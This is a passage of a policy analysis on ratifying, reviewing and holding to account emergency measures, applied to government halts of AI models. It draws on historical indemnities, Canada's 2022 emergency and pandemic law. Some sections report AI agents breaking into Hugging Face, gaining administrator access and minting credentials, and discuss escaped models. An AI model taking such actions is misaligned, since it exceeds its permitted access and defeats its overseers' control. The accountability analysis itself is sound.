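Justice Samuel Nelson, in dissent, thought the early captures were void and that no later approval could make them valid. Private law partly supports his view, since it restricts ratification that would take away rights others have already acquired. A company that went out of business during an unauthorized AI halt would have a similar complaint if Congress later approved the halt and canceled the company's claim for damages.

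### Forgiving officials who broke the law

Parliament has often dealt with illegal emergency measures by passing an act of indemnity, which protects those responsible from the legal consequences. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), called this the "legalisation of illegality". He thought it had advantages over giving officials unlimited power beforehand. An official who expected an indemnity could act, but could not be sure Parliament would pass one or how much it would cover. Dicey doubted that an ordinary act would protect someone who had treated a political prisoner with reckless cruelty.

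An Irish case shows the strength and limits of this restraint. During the rebellion of 1798, a sheriff named Thomas Judkin Fitzgerald had a teacher of French flogged on flimsy suspicion. The teacher sued, and a jury awarded him £500 despite an indemnity act, but the Irish Parliament then passed a broader act.

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, bases a general model on this practice. He worries that when lawyers stretch the law to fit an emergency, it stays stretched. He would rather have officials break the law openly in an extreme case, explain why, and leave the public to approve or punish them. The public could approve through an indemnity act, a pardon or an election, or the official could lose office, pay damages or go to prison.

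His best example is George Little, a navy captain during the hostilities with France in the late 1790s. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's instructions also covered ships coming from French ports, and Little captured one, a Danish vessel called the *Flying Fish*. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages, which Congress reimbursed in 1807. The owners were compensated, the law stayed as Congress had written it, and an officer who had followed orders did not bear the cost.

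The same approach could work for an official who disconnected an escaped AI model without authority. The official would say publicly that no law allowed the order, a court could award damages to customers who lost service, and Congress could decide whether to pay those damages. Congress would also need to protect the cloud company, which might otherwise refuse an order it knew was illegal. But this approach requires an official brave enough to act and a company willing to help, so it is a poor substitute for a law that covers a foreseeable measure such as disconnection.

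Gross argues that the uncertainty of approval deters abuse. An official who knows the public may refuse to approve has to believe that averting the danger is worth the personal risk. Suppose breaking the law carries ten years in prison if the public disapproves. The expected sentence is five years if the official sees a 50 percent chance of disapproval, but only about five weeks if the chance is 1 percent. The deterrent therefore depends on whether refusal is a serious possibility.

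### Why officials may expect forgiveness

There is good reason to think that approval after the fact is often not real approval, because people tend to support their leaders in a crisis. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 percent just before September 11 to 90 percent two weeks later. A legislature voting in that mood would probably forgive nearly anything done against the attackers.

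Gross expects citizens in an established democracy to be wary of an official's illegal action, and notes that a legislature can review it after the pressure of the crisis has passed. But waiting gives the official time to make the measure permanent, so Congress should examine the measure early and the official's conduct later.

Secrecy is a more basic problem because Gross's model depends on officials confessing. He acknowledges the objection that an official willing to break other laws might also ignore the duty of candor. In October 2001, Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. The public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005. In 2008 Congress gave legal immunity to telephone companies that had helped. An official who halted an AI model on classified grounds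 could likewise keep the decision from the public for years, particularly if the company agreed to say nothing.

Officials may also expect the government to pay for their mistakes. Gross concedes that when citizens sue federal officials personally for violating the Constitution, the government covers the cost almost automatically. He thinks the principle of personal responsibility still holds. Perhaps it does, but officials have little to fear from it if they never expect to pay.

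Approval can be slow, though. In 1815 a judge fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for defying his court while New Orleans was under martial law. Jackson paid the fine himself, and Congress took 29 years to refund it. That kind of uncertainty might strongly deter a modern official.

### Kosovo and an approval nobody could give

Ratification is harder between states because often no institution can give it. In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The United Nations Charter generally requires the Security Council to authorize force that is not self-defense, and the Council had not authorized the bombing. Russia and China would have vetoed an authorization, and the United States, Britain and France could veto any condemnation.

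Two days into the bombing, Russia proposed a resolution demanding that it stop. The Council rejected the resolution by 12 votes to 3, and seven of the 12 were not NATO members. Some lawyers see the vote as a form of approval. It is good evidence that those governments did not want to condemn the campaign, but declining to condemn an act is different from authorizing it.

The bombing lasted 78 days. On June 10, the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. It placed Kosovo under a UN civil administration and authorized an international security force with substantial NATO participation, but did not declare the bombing lawful. The Council's position resembled that of the principal who files a claim in a bankruptcy, because refusing to deal with the result would have left Kosovo without a government and might have restarted the war.

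The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which the Swedish government initiated, concluded in *The Kosovo Report* (2000) that NATO's 1999 intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it justified because diplomacy had failed and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's population from oppression.

That verdict is a reasonable moral judgment about the result, but it is not ratification. The commission's members represented no government and could not have authorized the war. Legitimacy as defined here also requires a decision to be lawful, so on that definition the verdict contradicts itself. If one state disabled a data center in another to stop a dangerous AI system, a panel of experts might later praise the decision in the same way, but the people living near the data center would still not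 have consented to it.

### Whether a "no" vote can undo anything

An official might take one of three measures against an AI system without legal authority and then ask Congress to approve it. Congress has the power to authorize such measures, at least if it respects constitutional rights, and it can vote on each one specifically. The measures differ in the other two conditions, what members can find out and whether they can still refuse.

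| Measure | What a "no" vote could restore | What it could not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a model for ten days | Service, and any days left in the pause | Lost time, and customers who moved to a rival |
| Destroying every copy of its weights | Money, through compensation | The model and some of the evidence |
| Seizing a data center | The building and computers | Customers' lost work and confidentiality |

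A pause leaves Congress with the most options. If members vote on day three of a ten-day pause, they can cancel the remaining week. A paused training run can usually continue from the last saved copy, and investigators can study the model in the meantime. By day eleven the pause is over, and members can decide only whether to pay compensation and whether to punish the official.

Even a short pause may not be fully reversible. Suppose a developer is 30 days ahead of its closest rival. A ten-day pause could erase a third of that lead, and no vote can restore it. If the rival is less careful, the public is worse off too. Pausing every American developer would preserve their relative positions, but foreign companies would keep working, and developers that had done nothing wrong would have a claim to compensation. The harm is still modest compared with that of an escape, so it is a reason to hold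 the vote early rather than to avoid pausing.

Once an official has destroyed a model's weights, Congress can undo almost nothing by refusing to approve the action. The developer could train a replacement, but this might cost more than $100 million and would not produce exactly the same model. Deletion also makes the knowledge condition harder to meet, because nobody could run the original again to test whether it was as dangerous as the official claimed. Deleting escaped copies from rented computers is much easier to reverse if the developer still holds the original.

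An official who could stop the danger by keeping the weights offline under seal should therefore do that and let Congress decide whether to delete them. Someone might steal the sealed copy, and if the official could not keep it safe, destroying it might be the right choice. But in a later vote, Congress would be judging the official rather than consenting to the destruction.

Seizing a data center can be only partly undone. The government can return the building, but it cannot make its agents forget what they read on other customers' computers. Refusing approval may also be dangerous if the escaped model is still running there, much as Congress could not safely dissolve Lincoln's army in August 1861. Many members would then approve the seizure simply to keep the model contained.

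Congress could vote first on whether the government should keep control of the data center for now and then, after an investigation, on whether to excuse the official who seized it. Members could approve disconnecting the escaped model and still refuse to protect agents who had searched unrelated customers' files. The first resolution should state that it does not settle the official's liability, so that a vote to prevent further harm does not accidentally excuse the official.

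## Do courts and inquiries hold fast decisions to account?

Before a legislature can fairly excuse or punish an official, somebody has to establish what the official did and whether the law allowed it. Courts and inquiries can both do this. A court can suspend an order while the case continues, rule the order unlawful and cancel it, and sometimes award money to the people it harmed. An inquiry can question everyone involved, publish an account of what happened, and judge whether the decision was wise as well as lawful, but its findings seldom bind anyone.

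Court cases are slow, so a company that received a halt order would probably first ask for interim relief, a temporary order that suspends a measure until the court decides the case. An American judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether waiting would cause it irreparable harm, and where the public interest lay. A government that says a model may kill people has a strong public interest argument. When judges reach the main question, they often defer to officials, accepting a reasonable judgment even if they would have decided differently. If the measure ends before they rule, the case may become moot, meaning there is no longer a live dispute, and the court then dismisses it without saying who was right.

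### Nine days of emergency in Canada

In early 2022, truck drivers and other opponents of COVID-19 rules occupied the center of Ottawa, Canada's capital, and blocked several border crossings. On February 14 the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that nobody had used before. The government banned some gatherings and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved in the protests. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on February 21 by 185 votes to 151, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Vote No. 32* (2022). The government revoked the declaration two days later.

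The act sets a high threshold for an emergency of this kind. The government must have reasonable grounds to believe there is a threat of serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. The situation must also be one that the provinces cannot handle and that no other Canadian law can address.

The group Canadian Frontline Nurses sued on February 18 and asked for an injunction. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court dismissed the request because the government had already given up the powers, as CFJC Today's *Judge dismisses bid to halt federal emergency measures, calling issue moot* (2022) reports. The main challenges continued. In the Attorney General of Canada's *AGC Factum on Motion to Strike* (2022), the government asked the court to throw them out, pointing to the parliamentary committee and the inquiry that the act requires. The court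 held that neither replaced judicial review, according to Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024).

Under the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act*, the government must set up an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency's end, and Parliament must have the report within 360 days. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led this inquiry, the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), which collected about 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, including Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and seven of his ministers. Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold. According to CPAC's *The Commission's Report* (2023), he did not find the facts overwhelming and said that "reasonable & informed people could reach a different conclusion".

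In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of Canada's Federal Court ruled that the government had acted outside the law when it invoked the Emergencies Act in response to the 2022 convoy protests. He also found that it had violated the protesters' freedom of expression and their right against unreasonable searches. York University's *Ultra Vires and Unreasonable* (2024) notes that he had been leaning toward the government before he heard the arguments, which is a good reason to give opponents of an emergency measure a proper hearing. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with him in January 2026.

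The judges and Rouleau applied the same threshold to much the same events, but they differed partly over what its words meant. The government argued that blocking vital infrastructure could amount to serious violence against property. The appeal court said this reading could cover almost any protest that blocked a pipeline or a railway. Setting the economic damage aside, it found little evidence of serious violence except a cache of weapons at Coutts, a border town in Alberta, and the police had dealt with that under ordinary law.

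Rouleau's inquiry and the appeal court also differed over how much to trust the cabinet. Canada's security intelligence service had advised that the protests were not a threat to national security. A memo to Trudeau promised a more detailed threat assessment, but nobody wrote one. The appeal court held this against the government. The judges knew about it because the country's top civil servant had admitted it at the inquiry, so the inquiry's evidence helped them reject the inquiry's conclusion. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author helped one of the challengers' lawyers, explains that the government had tried to keep such evidence out of court.

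The York article, written before the appeal, criticizes Mosley for claiming that only one interpretation was reasonable when an experienced judge had just reached another. That is a fair criticism of his wording, but the appeal court gave a better explanation. It deferred to the cabinet on whether to use the power once the legal conditions existed, but much less on whether they existed. Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026) reports that the government still says the courts judged it with hindsight. The docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* shows that the Court agreed on October 22 to hear the case and that written arguments will continue until May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

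An inquiry and a court could easily disagree in the same way over an AI halt. A phrase such as FRONTIER's "foreseeable and material risk" is open enough to interpretation that an inquiry could approve an order that a court later finds unlawful. A legislature should decide beforehand what follows from each finding, for example by making compensation depend on the court's ruling and changes in safety practice depend on the inquiry's report.

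### How long an answer takes

| Decision | Reviewer | Time to an answer | Measure still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seizure of steel mills, 1952 | Supreme Court | 55 days | Yes |
| US "reciprocal" tariffs, 2025 | Supreme Court | 324 days | Yes |
| Canada's emergency, 2022 | Rouleau inquiry | 368 days | No, it had lasted 9 days |
| Canada's emergency, 2022 | Federal Court | 708 days | No |
| UK detention of foreign terrorism suspects, 2001 | House of Lords | 3 years | Yes |
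| UK part in the invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Chilcot inquiry | 13 years | No |

The tariff case shows why interim relief matters. Trump announced the "reciprocal" tariffs on April 2, 2025, and a specialist trade court ruled against them only eight weeks later. But the government appealed, and the higher courts let it keep collecting the tariffs during the appeal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains. By then importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide who should get refunds, according to EY (2026).

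The government can refund a tariff, but it could not give back the years that the men in the Belmarsh case, named after a London prison, lost in detention. After September 11, Britain let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if they could not be deported. Nine detainees challenged the law, and in December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one that it violated their human rights. The court could not order their release. British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but the act remains in force until Parliament changes it. Most of the men stayed in detention until March 2005.

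Inquiries can be slower still. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The government set up an inquiry in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot, the retired civil servant who warned the Lords committee about emergency bills. He reported in July 2016, nine years after Tony Blair, the prime minister who took Britain into the war, had left office. The report took so long partly because officials argued for years over which secret documents he could publish. Chilcot found that Britain had gone to war before exhausting peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. He chose not to rule on whether the war was legal.

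The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a FRONTIER provisional order could last at most 45. None of the reviewers in the table finished that quickly. A lower court did rule against the steel seizure after 21 days, so judges can act fast when a measure is still in force and the question is mainly legal. But an appeals court suspended that ruling almost at once, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided the case. For a company to get a ruling during an AI halt, the statute would need to set the court a deadline, though perhaps not one as short as the 24 hours in the Dodd-Frank Act.

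Once the halt ended, the obstacle to a court challenge would be mootness. Canadian judges can choose to decide a case that no longer affects anyone, as Mosley did, but they often decline. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Finally, a judge who didn't just say 'it just doesn't matter'* (2024) complains that the same court dismissed a challenge to pandemic travel rules because the rules had ended. American federal judges have less choice because the Constitution limits them to live disputes. They make an exception for short measures that are likely to affect the same party again, but a company whose model the government halted once might struggle to prove that another halt was likely.

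A claim for money would solve this problem, because the dispute over payment continues after the order ends. People generally can't sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has consented, but Congress could consent in an AI law by letting a company or its customers claim a modest fixed sum for an unlawful halt. The ruling would matter more than the amount, because later officials would learn from it what the law allows.

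### Evidence that judges cannot easily test

Judges have usually deferred to governments that claim an emergency. Administrative Law Matters calls the Canadian rulings remarkable for that reason, but notes that the emergency was long over when the judges decided. By then, a wrong decision would not have risked deaths the next day. A judge reviewing a halt in its first week would face that risk, and would probably have to rely on intelligence reports the company could not see and computer records the judge could not interpret.

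The Belmarsh judges avoided part of this difficulty. All but one accepted the government's claim that there was a public emergency. The court still ruled against the detentions because the law applied only to foreigners, although the government admitted that some British citizens posed a similar threat. If the government could manage without detaining those citizens, it was hard to explain why it had to detain the foreigners. A judge could ask a similar question about an AI halt. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, the government should have been able to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's models, and a judge could have tested that explanation without predicting what Fable 5 would do.

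The Canadian appeal court used another method that requires little technical knowledge, asking whether the cabinet had obtained the assessment it needed from the people best placed to write it. A judge could likewise ask whether the commerce secretary had consulted the government's AI testers, what they advised, and why the secretary disagreed. This method would detect careless decisions more reliably than mistaken ones, since an official could collect the right reports and still misjudge the danger.

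In cases involving secret evidence, Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the material and argue against the government on behalf of the person affected. After reading the evidence, they generally may not discuss the case with that person without permission, so an advocate may read that a suspect met a terrorist on a certain date but be unable to ask him where he was. In its 2009 ruling on the Belmarsh detentions, the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates were not enough if the detainee knew too little about the allegations to instruct them.

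The restriction would be even more damaging in an AI case. An advocate who saw a suspicious computer record would need to ask the company's engineers whether it was normal, because few people outside the company could answer. Such records can also be misleading. In the July incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts the outside investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It would be better to give a few engineers at each large developer security clearances before any emergency, so that the advocate had someone to ask.

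American judges can also appoint their own experts instead of choosing between the two sides' witnesses, though they seldom do. It is hard to find an expert who understands frontier models and has no stake in the company or its rivals. A rapid review panel might handle this better. Congress could appoint a judge and, say, two engineers in advance, check them for conflicts of interest, and require them to rule on any halt within a week. But a standing panel that always works with the same officials may come to trust them too much, so its members should serve fixed terms and publish as much of their reasoning as secrecy permits.

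### Who investigated OpenAI?

The main accounts of the July break-in at Hugging Face come from reports published in August by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood, not from a court or public inquiry. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) says that on July 24 OpenAI promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, but gave no date. The two August reports appeared 33 days later, much faster than any inquiry in the table.

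OpenAI's report included facts that embarrassed the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and in a separate test another internal model had used key material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI also acknowledged that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which a company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have left out.

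The outside investigation was more limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood. They took no payment, but OpenAI controlled what they could see and could redact what they published. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

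Sources disagree even on the period the report covers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Forlini both give July 7 to 13, whereas Redwood's page for the report gives June 26 to July 13. The difference matters because the longer period includes June 27 and July 5, when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and the company continued its tests. In either case, the team was studying the agents' behavior, so its report is much better evidence of why the agents attacked than of whether OpenAI's managers were negligent.

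In response to the review, OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests, alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and automatically pause work if nobody resolved them, CyberScoop reports. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI can drop them at any time. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

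The United States briefly had a public body that might have held fast decisions to account. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major computer attacks. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to email accounts the company hosted, including those of senior American officials, and it criticized Microsoft's security culture. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and its authority came from an executive order instead of a statute. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

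The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, is a better model. Congress created it by law, so a president cannot abolish it with a memo, and gave it the power to demand evidence. Its reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, which helps it focus on causes instead of liability. A similar board for AI could have questioned the OpenAI staff who let the tests continue, with or without the company's consent. It would need its own engineers, though, and would compete for them with companies that pay far more than the government.

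### Does the prospect of review change decisions?

The evidence from Canada is mixed. In his *Remarks on the report of the Public Order Emergency Commission*, Prime Minister Trudeau said his government had known from the outset that there would be a public inquiry. Yet it declared the emergency without the threat assessment it had been promised. The prospect of an inquiry may have encouraged it to end the emergency quickly, but the police had largely cleared Ottawa by then, and the Senate might have voted against the emergency. Nobody can tell from one case which of these mattered.

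Review has a clearer effect on what governments do after they lose. According to meadowlakeNOW, Howard Sapers, whose civil liberties group brought one of the Canadian cases, said the appeal ruling would force future governments to consider how they meet the act's thresholds. He has an interest in saying so, but government lawyers can hardly ignore the decision when they advise a cabinet. After Belmarsh, the British government replaced detention without trial with control orders, which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. The orders applied to British citizens too, so the new law removed the discrimination partly by restricting more people.

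Trump responded to the tariff ruling by imposing new tariffs under other laws, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President's IEEPA Tariffs*. The ruling still constrained him, because the power he lost had no time limit, while the law he turned to first, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, caps tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. A commerce secretary who lost a case over an export letter might similarly turn to a properly limited AI law, if Congress had passed one.

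## What did pandemic emergency law show?

The COVID-19 pandemic strained most of these mechanisms at once. In early 2020 governments issued orders under old laws, rushed new ones through their legislatures, and sought approval before, during and after acting. Courts and inquiries have been judging the results ever since. In Britain, at least, ministers had the power to order a lockdown weeks before they decided to use it, so the law was not too slow for the virus there.

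### How an international health emergency begins

More than 190 countries have agreed to the International Health Regulations, which serve mainly as a warning system. A country that detects a suspicious outbreak must assess within 48 hours whether it is serious, is unusual, could cross borders, or might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Governments added that deadline after the SARS outbreak of 2003, as Vision IAS's *International Health Regulations (IHR) Amendments* (2025) explains.

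The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a country to verify them. On December 31, 2019, it learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, and it asked China about the cluster the next day.

If an outbreak looks dangerous enough, the WHO's director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The committee gives advice, but the director-general alone decides whether to declare an international emergency. A declaration lets the director-general issue nonbinding temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless extended. A country that goes further, for example by turning travelers away, must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot force it to.

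The committee met about the new coronavirus on January 22 and 23, 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. Its chair said half the members wanted a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020). Several others thought it was too early. WHO (2020) records that they objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice and that the committee asked the organization to consider an intermediate level of alert. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could have declared an emergency anyway, but he announced that he would not and cited the split, The Star (2020) reported.

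A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many, and 18 other countries had reported 83 in total. On January 30 the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency, and Tedros declared one, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020).

Governments lost much more time after the WHO's emergency declaration than the week critics often blame the WHO for losing before it. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the declaration could have come a week earlier, and it called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. Britain went into lockdown 53 days after the declaration. Other governments did more than the WHO advised. Its emergency committee had recommended no travel restrictions, and the next day the United States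 announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

### Declaring first and asking the experts later

On May 17, 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both countries' health ministers. He was the first director-general to do so before convening the emergency committee, WHO (2026) notes. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, and he issued recommendations on May 22, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

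This resembles ratification, except that the experts could have told Tedros he was wrong but could not have reversed the declaration. The arrangement is acceptable because the declaration forces nobody to do anything. If it had closed borders automatically, the affected countries would have had good reason to want a binding vote.

The early declaration did not contain the epidemic. By November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which identifies growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Experts said at the time that a 2024 declaration over mpox did little to get tests and vaccines to affected countries quickly (Associated Press, 2026). A declaration does not supply clinics, money or safe roads, though the Ebola epidemic might have been worse if Tedros had waited.

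After COVID-19, governments negotiated amendments to the regulations for two years and agreed on them by consensus in June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The main change to the alarm was a new level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs a coordinated response from whole governments. Tedros found that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

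In January 2020 the committee had asked for an alert level below the old one, which would have let the WHO warn governments while the evidence was still uncertain. The new level is above the old one, so it does not help an official who is unsure whether to issue any alert.

The amendments bound every country that did not reject them by a deadline, which for most was ten months after formal notice. They took effect in most member states on September 19, 2025. The United States, citing its sovereignty, and Italy had both rejected them that July. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, points out that the amendments give the WHO no new powers, so fears that it could order a lockdown look misplaced. A better objection is that counting silence as consent lets a government bind its country by doing nothing, without a vote in its own legislature.

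A separate Pandemic Agreement is further behind. WHO members adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025), but countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Developing countries don't want to hand over samples and genetic data without a guarantee of vaccines in return, while richer countries want users to be able to access the data anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

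WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November 2026 negotiators were aiming to finish the annex, which covers pathogen access and benefit-sharing, by May 2027. Even if they succeed, more than seven years will have passed since the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Governments still would not give an international body the power to command them after a pandemic that killed millions of people, and the agreement expressly denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns.

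### England's lockdown rested on a 1984 law

Parliament had authorized something like a lockdown long before COVID-19. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament widened in 2008, lets ministers restrict people and premises when infection seriously threatens public health. In an urgent case, ministers can sign regulations that take effect at once and lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days, not counting longer recesses. Sinclair (2020) notes that ministers were already using this urgent procedure on February 10, 2020.

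On the evening of March 23, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people they must stay at home. The regulations that made this a legal duty in England took effect on March 26, the day after Parliament left for its Easter break. For almost three days, people obeyed an instruction that the police had no clear power to enforce. The House of Commons did not approve the regulations until May 4, 39 days after they took effect.

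Parliament had also passed the Coronavirus Act 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. This law had stronger safeguards. It would expire after two years, and the Commons would vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021.

The lockdowns did not depend on the Coronavirus Act, so those votes did not amount to approval of them. The act was used mainly for more routine measures, such as holding court hearings by video and bringing retired nurses back to work. If the Commons had voted no, ministers could still have kept everyone at home under the 1984 act. Parliament had applied its most demanding review to a law that ministers hardly needed for their most severe measures.

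Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act, which sets a much shorter deadline for parliamentary approval. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *Statutory instruments, the Covid Act and the importance of pre-decision scrutiny* argues that ministers deliberately avoided the scrutiny that act would have brought. That motive is hard to prove, because the Civil Contingencies Act is a last resort and ministers already had enough power under the 1984 act. Still, their choice of law gave Parliament far fewer chances to reject the regulations.

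### What Parliament got to vote on

British ministers make most detailed rules through statutory instruments, which are regulations and orders made under powers from an earlier act. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) counts 582 pandemic-related instruments that ministers presented to the UK Parliament by March 3, 2022.

| Parliament's role | Instruments | Share |
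|---|---|---|
| Could annul the rule after ministers signed it into law | 417 | 72% |
| Had to approve the rule afterwards, or it would lapse | 118 | 20% |
| Had to approve the rule before it became law | 44 | 8% |
| Other procedures | 3 | Under 1% |

Of the 118 instruments that needed approval afterwards, 100 used the urgent power in the 1984 act. Only 27 of all 582 instruments relied on the Coronavirus Act. By convention, ministers should present a rule that Parliament can only annul at least 21 days before it takes effect, but they gave less notice for 228 of the 417. In 66 cases, a rule took effect before ministers had presented it to Parliament. From April 2020, Scottish ministers also regularly made rules first and sought approval afterwards, according to SPICe Spotlight's *COVID-19 legislation* (2021), from the Scottish Parliament's research service.

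These totals exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a change to company filing deadlines counts as much as a national lockdown. But Parliament approved most of the strictest restrictions late. These restrictions also changed quickly. In September 2020 ministers redrew the boundaries of local restrictions around Blackburn and Bradford twice in 12 hours. They also amended the rules for international travelers more than 50 times before replacing them. A legislature that votes several weeks later may be approving a rule that no longer exists.

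In the first weeks, most members of Parliament accepted that ministers had to act quickly. *Delegated legislation in the pandemic* (Lock, 2023) describes how concern grew as ministers continued to govern by regulation. In September 2020 a senior Conservative, Graham Brady, proposed that Parliament renew the Coronavirus Act only if ministers let it vote on new restrictions before they began. The Speaker did not allow a vote on Brady's proposal, but ministers faced a rebellion in their own party and promised to hold votes beforehand on major national measures where possible. *Building on the 'Brady amendment'* (Fox, 2020) examines the procedural obstacles that had limited scrutiny of the pandemic rules.

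Ministers kept the promise for the second national lockdown in England. The government's scientific advisers had suggested a short lockdown on September 21, and Johnson announced a longer one on October 31. The Commons approved it on November 4 by 516 votes to 38, and it began the next day. Parliament's approval took four days, compared with the 40 ministers had taken to decide. Waiting for a vote might have done more harm in March, when infections were doubling every few days, but by autumn there was little excuse for skipping it.

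### Rulings that came after people could go out again

Judges reviewed many lockdowns after they had ended. In December 2020, England's Court of Appeal held that the 1984 act authorized the first lockdown, even though the lockdown restricted healthy people as well as sick ones. The regulations had expired months before, but the judges ruled on the question because it mattered to the public.

On March 14, 2020, the Spanish government declared a "state of alarm" and confined people to their homes. Congress, the lower house of parliament, extended the measure six times. On July 14, 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the confinement was unconstitutional because it had suspended freedom of movement instead of merely limiting it. Suspending that right required a "state of exception", which Congress must approve in advance. The ruling helped people who were contesting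 fines, but the court said it did not by itself entitle anyone to compensation.

In October 2021 the same court ruled against a six-month extension of a later state of alarm. Congress had approved all six months in a single vote, and the court held that it had thereby given up its duty to supervise the government. The earlier emergency had failed because Congress had not consented beforehand, and its repeated votes did not make up for the government's use of the wrong procedure.

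New Zealand's leaders announced on television that people must stay at home from March 26, 2020, but the order requiring this came nine days later. In August 2020 the High Court held that the instruction had been a necessary and proportionate response to the crisis, but that it was unlawful for those nine days because no law required people to obey. A government could easily make the same mistake with AI by announcing that a company "must" turn off a model before any official has signed an order.

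### Did respecting the rules cost lives?

The best comparative evidence comes from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy. In *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), its researchers Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues examined emergency measures in 144 countries during 2020. They looked for seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including measures with no end date, limits on the legislature's role and restrictions on the media. They found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths.

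Strict measures do not necessarily violate safeguards. A government can close every restaurant in the country and still set an end date and let the legislature vote. The study therefore does not address whether lockdowns saved lives, but it casts modest doubt on the claim that governments had to ignore the usual safeguards to save them. The doubt is only modest because some governments undercounted their dead, probably most often the governments that also restricted journalists. Still, neither this study nor Bjørnskov and Voigt's work on natural disasters supports the idea that safeguards increase deaths.

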